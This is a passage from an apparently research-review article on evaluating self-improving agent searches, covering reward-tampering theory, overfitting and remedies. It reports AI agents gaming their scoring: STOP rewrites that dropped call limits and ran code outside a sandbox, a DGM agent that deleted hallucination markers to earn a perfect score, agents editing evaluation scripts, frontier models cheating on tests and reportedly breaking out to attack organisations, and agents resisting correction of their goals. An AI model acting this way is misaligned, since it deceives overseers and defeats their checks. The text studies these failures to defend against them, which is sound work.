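One remedy is to test the selection rule too. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs together with the strategy for choosing and modifying them. Each strategy runs for a tenth of the budget and is scored on how much the best program improved. If progress stalls, a language model uses the record of earlier strategies to write a replacement. On a signal-processing task, the search moved from random selection through several other strategies and finished 34.1% above a search that stayed random. A strategy that favored one lineage without improving the best program would soon face replacement. In DGM-H's experiment,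 by contrast, a new rule took over only because its agent was the newest.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite its parent selection during a run, check the results of the next batch of attempts and decide whether to withdraw the change. The task evaluator and the number of attempts stay fixed. Organon beat EvoX on all ten tasks of a programming benchmark, but its agent could also change its memory, tools and instructions, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing parent selection. *Dream-RSI* (2026) tests new exploration policies on recorded search trees before using them. This takes little compute, but the recordings cannot show what an unexplored branch would have produced.

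These checks can catch a selector that wastes the budget. They are much worse at catching one that steers the search toward a flaw in the evaluator, because scores would rise and the selector would appear to be working well.

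## When agents tamper with their own scoring

A program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite the part that defines success. Theorists studied this problem long before language models could edit software. Their main answer was to have the program judge each rewrite by the goal it had beforehand. Archive searches such as the DGM do not do this, so they lack this protection.

### Rewriting only after a proof

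Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's task, and the other searches for proofs about the whole system. The machine starts with a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function u. A typical utility function is the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life:

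u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at the present moment t and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher pairs each possible rewrite with an attempt to prove the following statement:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The machine carries out the rewrite only if it finds a proof. The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting has no advantage.

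A rewrite may replace almost any of the software, including the proof searcher. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Suppose the utility function u counts the parcels a robot delivers. A new function that rewards the robot fully for standing still would lead to fewer deliveries, so the machine could not prove that adopting it raises u. A change that produced the same count with less computing time could pass.

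The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove with its available time and storage, which rules out nearly all improvements to practical software. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how the agent's language model was trained. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the proof requirement when they designed the DGM.

Even a perfect proof searcher could tamper with its rewards, because the rewards in the formula reach the machine as inputs. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The proof requirement protects this rule, but it does not guarantee that the bits reflect real events. If the machine could prove that interfering with a sensor would set both bits to 1, it would have a valid proof that interfering raises its utility.

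### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes ideal planners that can change their own utility function at any moment. Whether such a planner makes the change depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate future events and whether it accounts for how the change would affect its own later actions.

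Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent expects to win 6 of its next 10 games if it leaves the function alone. If it replaced the function, it would have no reason to play well and would win none.

| Type of agent | Function it applies to future games | Who it assumes will play them | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
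|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever it has at the time | Either version | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its modified self | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its scoring function. The ignorant agent sees no difference between replacing the function and keeping it, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its function.

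The formulas for the hedonistic and realistic agents differ mainly in a subscript. At time t, the hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) u_{k+1}(h_k), where h_k is everything that has happened up to step k and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The realistic agent uses u_t in place of u_{k+1}, so it evaluates the whole future with the utility function it has when it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself it creates will also act optimally by the original function.

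The theorem assumes that the agent can foresee the effects of every modification. It also implies that an agent will preserve even a mistaken utility function and resist designers who try to correct it. According to a footnote, the theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so the agent could still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

### Tampering with the scorer's input

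In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish between changing the program that computes the reward and changing the information that program receives. A self-driving car would be changing the information if it used a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

To address changes to the program, they use an idea they credit to Schmidhuber, in which the agent simulates the results of each plan and scores them with its current reward function. Let R(S_t; Θ_t) be the reward for state S_t under the reward function in force at time t. An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of these terms. The modified agent, deciding at time k, maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead, so switching to a more generous reward function does not raise a plan's score.

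This agent may still resist correction, depending on how it plans. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. Meeting the user would correct the error. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both and collects both. An agent that scores plans by its present function and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function will control all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

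None of this helps against false inputs, because the current reward function will also give a high reward for a false report. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

### Why archive search lacks this protection

The agents in these papers compare plans before acting, so a designer can choose which function they use for the comparison. An archive search creates the child, runs it and records the score without first comparing plans. If any part of the scoring depends on the child's code, the search uses the scoring process as the child has altered it. The hedonistic agent values its future in the same way.

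Freezing and quarantining the evaluator is a substitute for the theoretical safeguard, but it protects only what is actually outside the agents' code, and it doesn't discourage agents from tampering. If a language model makes 99 legitimate rewrites and then one that inflates the score, the search is likely to favor the agent with the inflated score as a parent.

An early language-model system shows this kind of selection. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an "improver", a short program that asks GPT-4 for better versions of another program and returns the one with the highest score. They then applied the improver to its own code, scoring each version by the average result of the programs it produced for a set of test tasks.

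The researchers limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. At first, the software did not strictly enforce these limits. Most of the programs that GPT-4 wrote obeyed them, but the improver selected the programs that ignored them because those scored better. Revised improvers also often left out the written limits as a "simplification", and at least one tried to raise its own limits.

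Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often rewrites switched off a safety restriction. They generated 10,000 independent rewrites of the first improver and searched the code for signs that it ran programs outside a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. They found such signs in 0.42% of the rewrites by GPT-4 and 0.12% of those by GPT-3.5. Adding a warning to the code did not reduce the rates. The explanations in GPT-4's code mentioned efficiency and gave no hint of bad intent.

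At a rate of 0.42%, a search with 80 rewrites, the number in the DGM's main run, would have a 29% chance of producing at least one such edit. With 1,000 rewrites, the chance would be over 98%. Leaving a sandbox does not in itself raise a score, but an equally rare edit that did raise it would need to appear only once for selection to start spreading it.

In the same project, one program received an accuracy score of over 1,000%. The task was to predict the labels of strings of ones and zeros, and the scoring code divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test cases. The program returned its predictions in an array with unexpected dimensions, and the scoring code counted far more matches than there were test cases instead of reporting an error. Strictly speaking, this was evaluation gaming, since nobody had changed the scoring code. The problem was easy to notice because the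 score was impossible, but a flaw that raised accuracy from 70% to 85% could have been mistaken for progress.

Some later designs separate the agent from its scoring even less. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let an agent modify its own code in the computer's memory while it runs, without requiring a proof. The agent can also inspect the variables and functions that make up its task environment. In the published algorithm, the agent can rewrite the step that calls the scoring function and stores the result.

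### A perfect score from missing markers

The DGM's side experiment on hallucination is the clearest case of tampering in an archive search, because the agents could neither edit nor read the checking code. When its input grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log it described six tests passing in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the DGM could evolve a harness that prevented this.

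They kept the settings of the main SWE-bench experiment but changed the score and used only three tasks, reasoning that a harness that allowed hallucination on one task would probably allow it on others. For each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and could then earn a second if the model used tools every time the harness called it. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

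To detect invented tool calls, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated a tool call would copy the markers too, so the checking functions looked for them in the model's own text. The agents had instructions not to change the markers.

The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents, node 96 and node 114, named for their places in the family tree. Node 96 scored 1.67, or five of the six available points. Its ancestors first improved the record of real tool calls so that the harness could detect invented ones. The lineage then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the model's text. Zhang and colleagues consider this a genuine but partial solution. Deleting an invented call keeps it from misleading anyone later, but the model may still be inventing calls as often as before.

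Node 114 received the full score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers and instead stored each tool's name, input and result in a structured record. The checking functions found no markers, so they reported no hallucinations, although the model could still invent tool calls. A code comment called the edit a format change, and a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

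The code does not show whether the model meant to defeat the check, and the search would have treated the edit the same way in either case. Node 114 had the highest score of the run, and node 96 had the second highest. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by examining what the agent had changed.

Node 114 tampered with the input to the scoring function, in the terms of the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues. The frozen check depended on evidence from the agent's own code, and a sounder design would collect that evidence outside that code. For example, separate software between the agent and the language model could record every real tool call in storage that the agent cannot write to.

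Zhang and colleagues report that hiding the checking functions made such exploits rarer, but they give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hiding the functions also did not conceal everything about the checks, because an agent told to leave certain markers alone can infer that they matter. Node 114's edit removed exactly those markers.

### What locking the evaluator achieves

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of protecting the scoring code in *RewardHackingAgents*, a benchmark for agents that train machine-learning models. As in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, each run takes place in a fresh folder that contains a training script, an evaluation script and the data. The agent proposes edits, and the software applies them, trains the model and reports its score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and deciding whether a sentence is positive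 or negative.

The benchmark tracks two kinds of cheating: tampering with the evaluation script, and leakage, which means using test data or test answers during training. Atinafu and Cohen ran the tasks under four sets of rules. In the strictest, a clean copy of the scoring code outside the folder computed the score, and the software blocked access to test data during training. The other three left out one or both protections.

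A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in 120 runs for each set of rules with each of two language models. The more informative runs used two ordinary agents that were told to improve the score but not encouraged to cheat. Each set of rules had 240 of these runs with each model, for a total of 1,920.

| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary runs compromised |
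|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents tried to tamper in half of their runs and never tried to reach the test data. Locking the scoring code eliminated successful tampering but raised the ordinary agents' median running time by 25 to 31%, because the software had to run extra checks and trusted scoring. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2%, and the detectors raised no false alarms.

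The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The two models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Qwen1.5 model (7 billion), are small and old by 2026 standards. Atinafu and Cohen also counted any edit to the evaluation script or to the reporting of the score as an attempt, whatever its purpose. A rate of exactly one half for both models is also odd. The runs were split equally between two agent designs, so the rate would be 50% if one design always edited the evaluation script and the other never did.

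The lock works however often agents tamper, because editing the local copy of the scoring code no longer changes the final score. It adds a quarter to the running time, which seems reasonable because the score can't be trusted without it.

Leakage needs a separate defense because a locked scorer cannot detect it. Suppose a model memorizes the answers to all 1,000 test questions during training but would get only 70% right on new ones. The scorer reports 100%, which is the model's true score on the test, and the scoring code is intact, so a check for tampering finds nothing wrong. The defense has to come earlier, by blocking the training process from reading the answer files.

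This defense is harder to make complete. The benchmark's monitoring could miss files that the agent read through a separate program, and Atinafu and Cohen recommend enforcing the restrictions in the operating system. In an archive search, a leak could also outlast the agent that caused it. If an agent saves test answers in its code or a memory file, its descendants can inherit them without opening the test files.

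### How often current models cheat

Evaluators have published many reports of cheating by stronger models, but the figures are hard to compare, partly because detection methods differ. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, describes two ways of finding cheating by OpenAI's o3 model. On research tasks with open-ended scores, staff looked for suspiciously high results. They then read every run in the task families where they had found cheating and discovered far more attempts, many of which had failed. On a second set of tasks, no score could exceed 1, so a successful cheat looked like any other success, and METR had another model read the outputs. Both methods also flagged many innocent runs.

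In an archive search with a pass-or-fail benchmark, as in METR's second set of tasks, high scores alone will not expose tampering. Failed attempts at tampering also matter, because an agent with a harmless but unsuccessful edit can stay in the archive and pass the edit on to children that might complete it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find hidden text. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The frequency of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training. AISI used an automated monitor to check the transcripts, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed cases.

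AISI defines cheating as any shortcut that is forbidden or outside the scope of the task. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Because this definition is so broad, the results do not measure how often models tamper with a score. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it cheated.

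*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more figures from 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test, using various methods to obtain the grading rubric. The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

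Most of these cases are leakage, since the models sought the answers and did not change the scoring code. The small models in *RewardHackingAgents* never attempted leakage, so their results don't reliably predict what a stronger model would do in the same folder. Models also still tamper with scoring. The US standards agency NIST cites METR's observation of models "modifying the tests or scoring code", often successfully. But none of these reports isolates how often current models tamper with scoring, and the rates above come from tasks chosen for other purposes. The studies that Rogero collects have conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more.

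Instructions do not appear to solve the problem. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt also asked it not to cheat, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer would have intended. These results come from one setup, but they are consistent with node 114, whose parent removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone.

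Technical barriers work better, but agents may look for ways around them. When Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get past the block. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models taking tests broke out onto the internet and attacked several organizations, including the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents became more capable. They preferred agents with no incentive to tamper, a property that selection by score does not provide.

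## Overfitting to a test set that is used again and again

An evaluator can produce misleading scores even when its tests are correct and the agents have no access to it, because the top score in a long search usually reflects luck as well as ability. We can calculate the size of this effect.

### How lucky the winner is

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each of which would solve exactly 50% of tasks in the long run, and scores each of them on 60 tasks. The standard error of one score, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is

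√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 points.

Any single score is unbiased, since it is as likely to fall above 50% as below. But the highest of 80 independent scores averages about 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the winner should score about 66%. A researcher who started with one of these agents and reported the winner would announce a 16-point gain when the true gain was zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with a formal treatment of it for adaptive searches.

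The table gives the winner's expected score in searches of other sizes, with every agent still at a true 50%.

| Agents | 60 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 80 | 66% | 59% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 61% | 55% |

Extra agents inflate the top score slowly. Extra tasks reduce the inflation faster, and four times as many tasks cut it in half.

The calculation assumes that the agents' scores are independent. In a real search, the agents share code and a language model and attempt the same tasks, so they tend to succeed and fail together. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would halve and the winner would score about 58%.

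It also assumes that no agent is better than another. If the agents' true rates varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the same as the noise, the winner would score about 72% and have a true rate of about 61%. The search would have found a better agent, but the measured gain would be about twice the real one.

The DGM's staged scoring reduces the effect of luck by testing its best agents on 140 more SWE-bench tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 50% that scored 66% on the first 60 tasks should score about 55% over all 200. The score is still somewhat inflated because it includes the first 60 tasks.

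### The same agents on more tasks

The Polyglot experiments allow a direct check for overfitting. Both the DGM and DGM-H used 50 tasks from this coding benchmark to select agents. The researchers then ran the starting agent and the best agent on the full benchmark, most of which the search had never used. The results for DGM-H are medians of five runs.

| Search | Score on the 50 search tasks | Gain | Score on the full benchmark | Gain |
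|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 14.0% → 38.0% | 24.0 | 14.2% → 30.7% | 16.5 |
| DGM-H | 14.0% → 34.0% | 20.0 | 8.4% → 26.7% | 18.3 |

The best agents from the DGM and DGM-H searches each scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks used in the search. The DGM lost almost a third of its gain and DGM-H less than a tenth, because DGM-H's starting agent also scored 5.6 points lower on the full benchmark, while the DGM's did not. Chance could easily explain this difference between the starting agents, since a score of 14% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. The results therefore do not show that DGM-H overfits less.

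The 7.3-point drop is much smaller than the 17 points of inflation that 80 equally good, independent agents would produce at this score. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the drop on new tasks alone must be somewhat larger, but most of the improvement was still real.

The DGM's transfer tests between SWE-bench and Polyglot support this. On Polyglot, the agent evolved on SWE-bench came within 1.8 points of the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, possibly because most Polyglot tasks need a solution in only one file, so agents have little reason to develop tools for editing several files at once.

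Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent was slightly better at Python and worse at the other languages than the agent evolved on all the languages. It still did far better than the starting agent on languages not used during the search.

Tests with other language models reused the tasks from the search, so they can show whether the improvements depend on one model but not whether they overfit those tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved SWE-bench harness solved 33.0% of tasks, compared with 23.0% for the original. This gain was a third as large as the gain with the model used in the search, while the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger than either.

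### Evidence from automated machine learning

Researchers in automated machine learning faced this problem long before anyone evolved agents. Their searches tune hyperparameters, the settings that a model does not learn during training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. The search trains a model with each configuration, scores it on validation data and keeps the best-scoring one.

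Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, trace warnings about this problem back more than 25 years. In 2010, Cawley and Talbot showed on synthetic data that validation performance can keep improving while test performance gets worse. They had less evidence from real data, though in one case a more flexible version of a method appeared to overfit the validation data but a simpler version did not.

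To measure the damage, Schneider and colleagues follow the search's current favorite, the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the favorite's true error minus the lowest true error of any favorite up to that point:

overtuning = test error(current favorite) − min test error(all favorites so far).

Relative overtuning is the rise in test error from the best favorite to the final one, divided by the largest improvement that any favorite made over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 30%, a later favorite reaches 20% and the final one has 22%. The search has lost 2 of the 10 points it gained, so relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final error were 31%, relative overtuning would be 1.1, and the final configuration would be worse than the first.

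Schneider and colleagues calculated this ratio for seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test results. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved the test result, because the ratio is unstable for such runs. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a ratio below 0.1. In about 10%, the search ended with a worse configuration than its first. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in over 15%.

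In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 configurations, the odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 rows of data than with 500. They were 38% lower when the search replaced a single validation split with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and validates on each in turn. Flexible models had higher odds. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were five times those for a simple linear model. The odds also rose with the number of configurations tried, then leveled off.

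Agent searches have a high risk of overfitting to their validation sets. These sets are small because running an agent is expensive, and a harness is ordinary code that can store any pattern in them.

The main opposing evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants repeatedly see their scores on a public part of the test data, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), whose study Schneider and colleagues summarize, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in these contests.

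The two findings are compatible if the test sets differ in size. With 80 equally good candidates and 10,000 test examples, the winner's score would be inflated by only 1.2 points on average, and real differences between entries would easily exceed that. Schneider and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that a reused test set is harder to overfit when the task has many possible answers. A pass-or-fail benchmark has only two outcomes per task, though passing a coding test by chance is much harder than guessing a label correctly.

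Studies disagree on whether longer searches overfit more. Fabris and Freitas (2019) found no significant link between a search's length and the gap between validation and test scores on 17 datasets. Schröder and colleagues (2025) found one on 64 datasets, for an optimizer that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. They distinguish the luck in picking a winner from the optimizer's adaptation to the validation data. A self-improving agent search is exposed to both, since its meta agent may read the logs of failed tasks and write code tailored to those tasks.

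### Agents that enter Kaggle contests

Machine-learning agents are a closer parallel to agent search. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studies agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle contests. Each agent writes model-training programs, improves them through search, and submits the one with the highest validation score. The main measure is how often a submission would have won a medal.

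One of these agents, AIDE, ran for 24 hours with 20 repetitions per contest. Its medal rate kept rising when measured by its own validation scores, but its true medal rate leveled off and then declined slightly.

To find out where the loss occurred, Toledo and colleagues replaced validation scores with test scores at different stages. Using test scores throughout raised the medal rate by 9.4 and 12.4 points for two agents that explored widely, and by 15 and 16.6 points for two greedy ones. Using test scores only to choose the final program, while validation scores still guided the search, raised it by 9 to 13 points. This closed the whole gap for the exploring agents and over 60% of it for the greedy ones.

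The search had therefore already found good programs, and the main problem was choosing the best of them by validation score. A practical response is to keep several finalists. Counting the best of the top three programs by validation score raised performance by about 10%.

The 9 to 13 points probably overstate the loss, because choosing the program with the highest of many test scores also favors lucky ones. No real method could recover the part of the gap that comes from this luck.

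Many of the same researchers later doubted that overfitting was the cause. In the earlier systems, each agent chose its own validation split and reported its own score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) moved both tasks outside the agents. It divides the labeled data once into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program. It hides the labels of the last two parts and scores every program in a separate container. Agents see only the score that guides the search.

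They tested both arrangements on 30 contests with three runs each. The table shows the average percentile rank the submissions would have had among the human entrants.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden and external | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed evaluation, the agents kept improving. Choosing the final program with the data that had guided the search gave almost the same results as choosing it with the untouched 10%. Serious overfitting should have made the first method noticeably worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline, although they expect real overfitting could still appear in longer searches.

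The comparison between the two ways of choosing is good evidence against severe overfitting in these runs. The cause of the earlier decline is less certain, because the new arrangement simultaneously fixed the split, hid the labels and took the scoring code away from the agents. In one failure under the old arrangement, a bug in an agent's evaluation code produced a perfect validation score regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search. External scoring would have prevented that even if every program had used a different split.

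### Harness searches judged on new tasks

Two studies from 2026 applied stricter tests to harness evolution. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best one using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The table shows the share of test tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

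| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues read this as severe overfitting, but the search achieved little even when they evolved and tested harnesses on the same 89 tasks, where the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The searches were also short, with a budget of five rounds, and 10 validation tasks are too few to tell good harnesses apart, since each task is worth 10 percentage points. The experiment shows that this search did not produce a generally better harness, but it is weaker evidence that overfitting was the reason.

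A second comparison is more damaging to the claims for harness evolution on this benchmark. The starting harness, given five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, solved 82.0% of them, counting a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests. Five rounds of harness evolution also gave each task five attempts and solved 79.0% by the same measure. Much of the apparent improvement from evolving the harness can therefore come from repeated attempts.

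Evolving the harness did help in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the harness as it played. But each harness was developed for one game and scored on that same game. Fitting the game closely is the goal for someone who only wants to do well at it, but the result is not evidence that the harness would help elsewhere.

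Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to separate the sources of a gain. They compare four scores on the search tasks: the starting harness, the evolved harness, the starting harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, and the evolved harness with any detected shortcuts removed. An AI agent looks for shortcuts that exploit features of the benchmark, and a person reviews its proposals. The gain then splits into three parts:

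- overfitting = evolved − evolved without shortcuts
- extra computation = starting with more computation − starting
- remainder = evolved without shortcuts − starting with more computation

Suppose the starting harness scores 40%, or 45% with more computation, and the evolved harness scores 70%, or 55% without its shortcuts. Of the 30-point gain, 15 points come from overfitting and 5 from extra computation. The remaining 10 points are an upper limit on general improvement, since the audit may miss some shortcuts.

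Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. One extreme case came from ALFWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out household tasks described in text. The evolved harness contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, along with fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. It solved every search task without calling the language model.

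The 54% average combines two very different groups of results. Thirteen of the 21 combinations used ALFWorld or LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark where the search could exploit a recurring correct answer choice. In those, overfitting made up about 85% of the gain on average. In the other eight, which used SWE-bench or a test of creative associations, it made up about 3% on average. The amount of overfitting seems to depend on how many regularities the benchmark contains. The low figure for SWE-bench is consistent with the DGM's successful transfer from that benchmark, but the DGM's best agent also made several attempts at each task, so some of its gain may have come from extra computation.

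The remainder can also mislead. In two of the SWE-bench combinations, Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to it, yet the evolved harness did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. A held-out test can also miss overfitting. New ALFWorld tasks come from the same templates, so a table of object locations can pass a test on them. Tasks from a different source would show that the table doesn't generalize.

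Validation scores did not reliably prevent overfitting either. In one of the search methods, the agent proposing changes could see total validation scores but not results on individual tasks, and this was not enough to prevent overfitting. Choosing the final harness by validation score was not enough either. Validation tasks drawn from the same benchmark share its regularities, much as held-out tasks share a grader's systematic errors, which the next section covers.

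### Drawing a new validation split each time

The simplest remedies are to use more validation data and to average over several splits, but both require more computation. Changing the split for each configuration, called reshuffling, requires less. In ordinary tuning, the software sets aside perhaps 20% of the data once and validates every configuration on it. With reshuffling, it draws a new random 20% for each configuration and trains on the rest.

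This looks like a mistake, because some configurations will get easier validation data than others. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, explain why it can help. They treat each validation result as the true error plus noise, and for two different configurations i and j they write the covariance of the noise as

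Cov(noise i, noise j) = τ² × K(i, j).

K(i, j) is the covariance when configurations i and j use the same validation data, so τ² is 1 for a fixed split. If each configuration is validated on its own random 20% of the data, any two validation sets share only about a fifth of their examples, and τ² falls to 0.2.

Shared noise is useful when it affects all configurations equally, because it cancels out in comparisons. But similar configurations tend to benefit from the same quirks in the data. A fixed split may therefore make a whole region of poor configurations look good, and the search cannot detect the error. With reshuffled splits, the configurations in that region no longer all benefit from the same quirks, so a good configuration elsewhere has a better chance of ranking first. The theory predicts that reshuffling helps when many configurations have similar true errors and the noise is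 only weakly shared. When the best configuration is clearly better than the rest, reshuffling only adds noise.

Nagler and colleagues tested reshuffling on ten datasets with four learning algorithms, using 500 random configurations per search and 5,000 rows held out for the final test. It helped most when configurations were scored on a single split by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. In that setting, reshuffling often matched ordinary five-fold cross-validation while training one model per configuration instead of five. It made almost no difference to cross-validation, which already uses every row for validation. It usually made results worse on small datasets scored by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors.

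Schneider and colleagues later reanalyzed these runs and also found mixed results. Across all settings, reshuffling slightly raised the odds of overtuning. With a single split and ROC AUC as the metric, it lowered those odds by 23% and led to better final models, but it also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores. The best-of-many calculation predicts this wider gap, since more independent noise raises the luckiest candidate's score. Reshuffling can therefore improve the choice of model while making the winner's reported score less trustworthy.

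Reshuffling improves results by changing one part of the evaluator, the sample of data, while keeping the labels and the scoring rule fixed. An agent search could do the same by drawing 60 tasks from a larger pool for each new agent. An agent's true quality U(a) would not change, because every sample would come from the same collection D. This differs from letting an agent remove the tasks it fails, because neither the agent nor its score would influence the draw.

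AIRA2 seems to be evidence against reshuffling, because a fixed split was part of what ended the decline. But the agents it used for comparison chose their own splits and validation methods, so a program could score well because its agent had chosen an easy test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not try random splits drawn by the outer software. Nagler and colleagues tested only tabular data with two classes, so it remains unknown whether reshuffling would help a search over agents.

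### Revealing less about each score

Other remedies keep the data fixed and limit what the search learns from it. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 for contest leaderboards. It announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin:

1. Score the new entry on the hidden data, but do not reveal the result.
2. If it beats the best announced score by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and announce it as the new best.
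3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

With a margin of 2 points and a best score of 50%, a team whose entry scores 51% learns only that the best is still 50%. An entry that scores 54% becomes the new best. Small lucky gains are not reported, so nobody can build on them, and the announced score can rise at most 50 times between 0 and 100%.

The Ladder is better for choosing a final agent than for choosing parents. An archive search such as the DGM also needs scores for its weaker agents, and the Ladder shows only that those agents did not set a record.

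Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, also in 2015. It compares each candidate's score on the training data, which the search can use freely, with its score on a hidden holdout set. If the two scores agree to within a threshold, it returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The threshold is also noisy, so repeated queries cannot locate it exactly.

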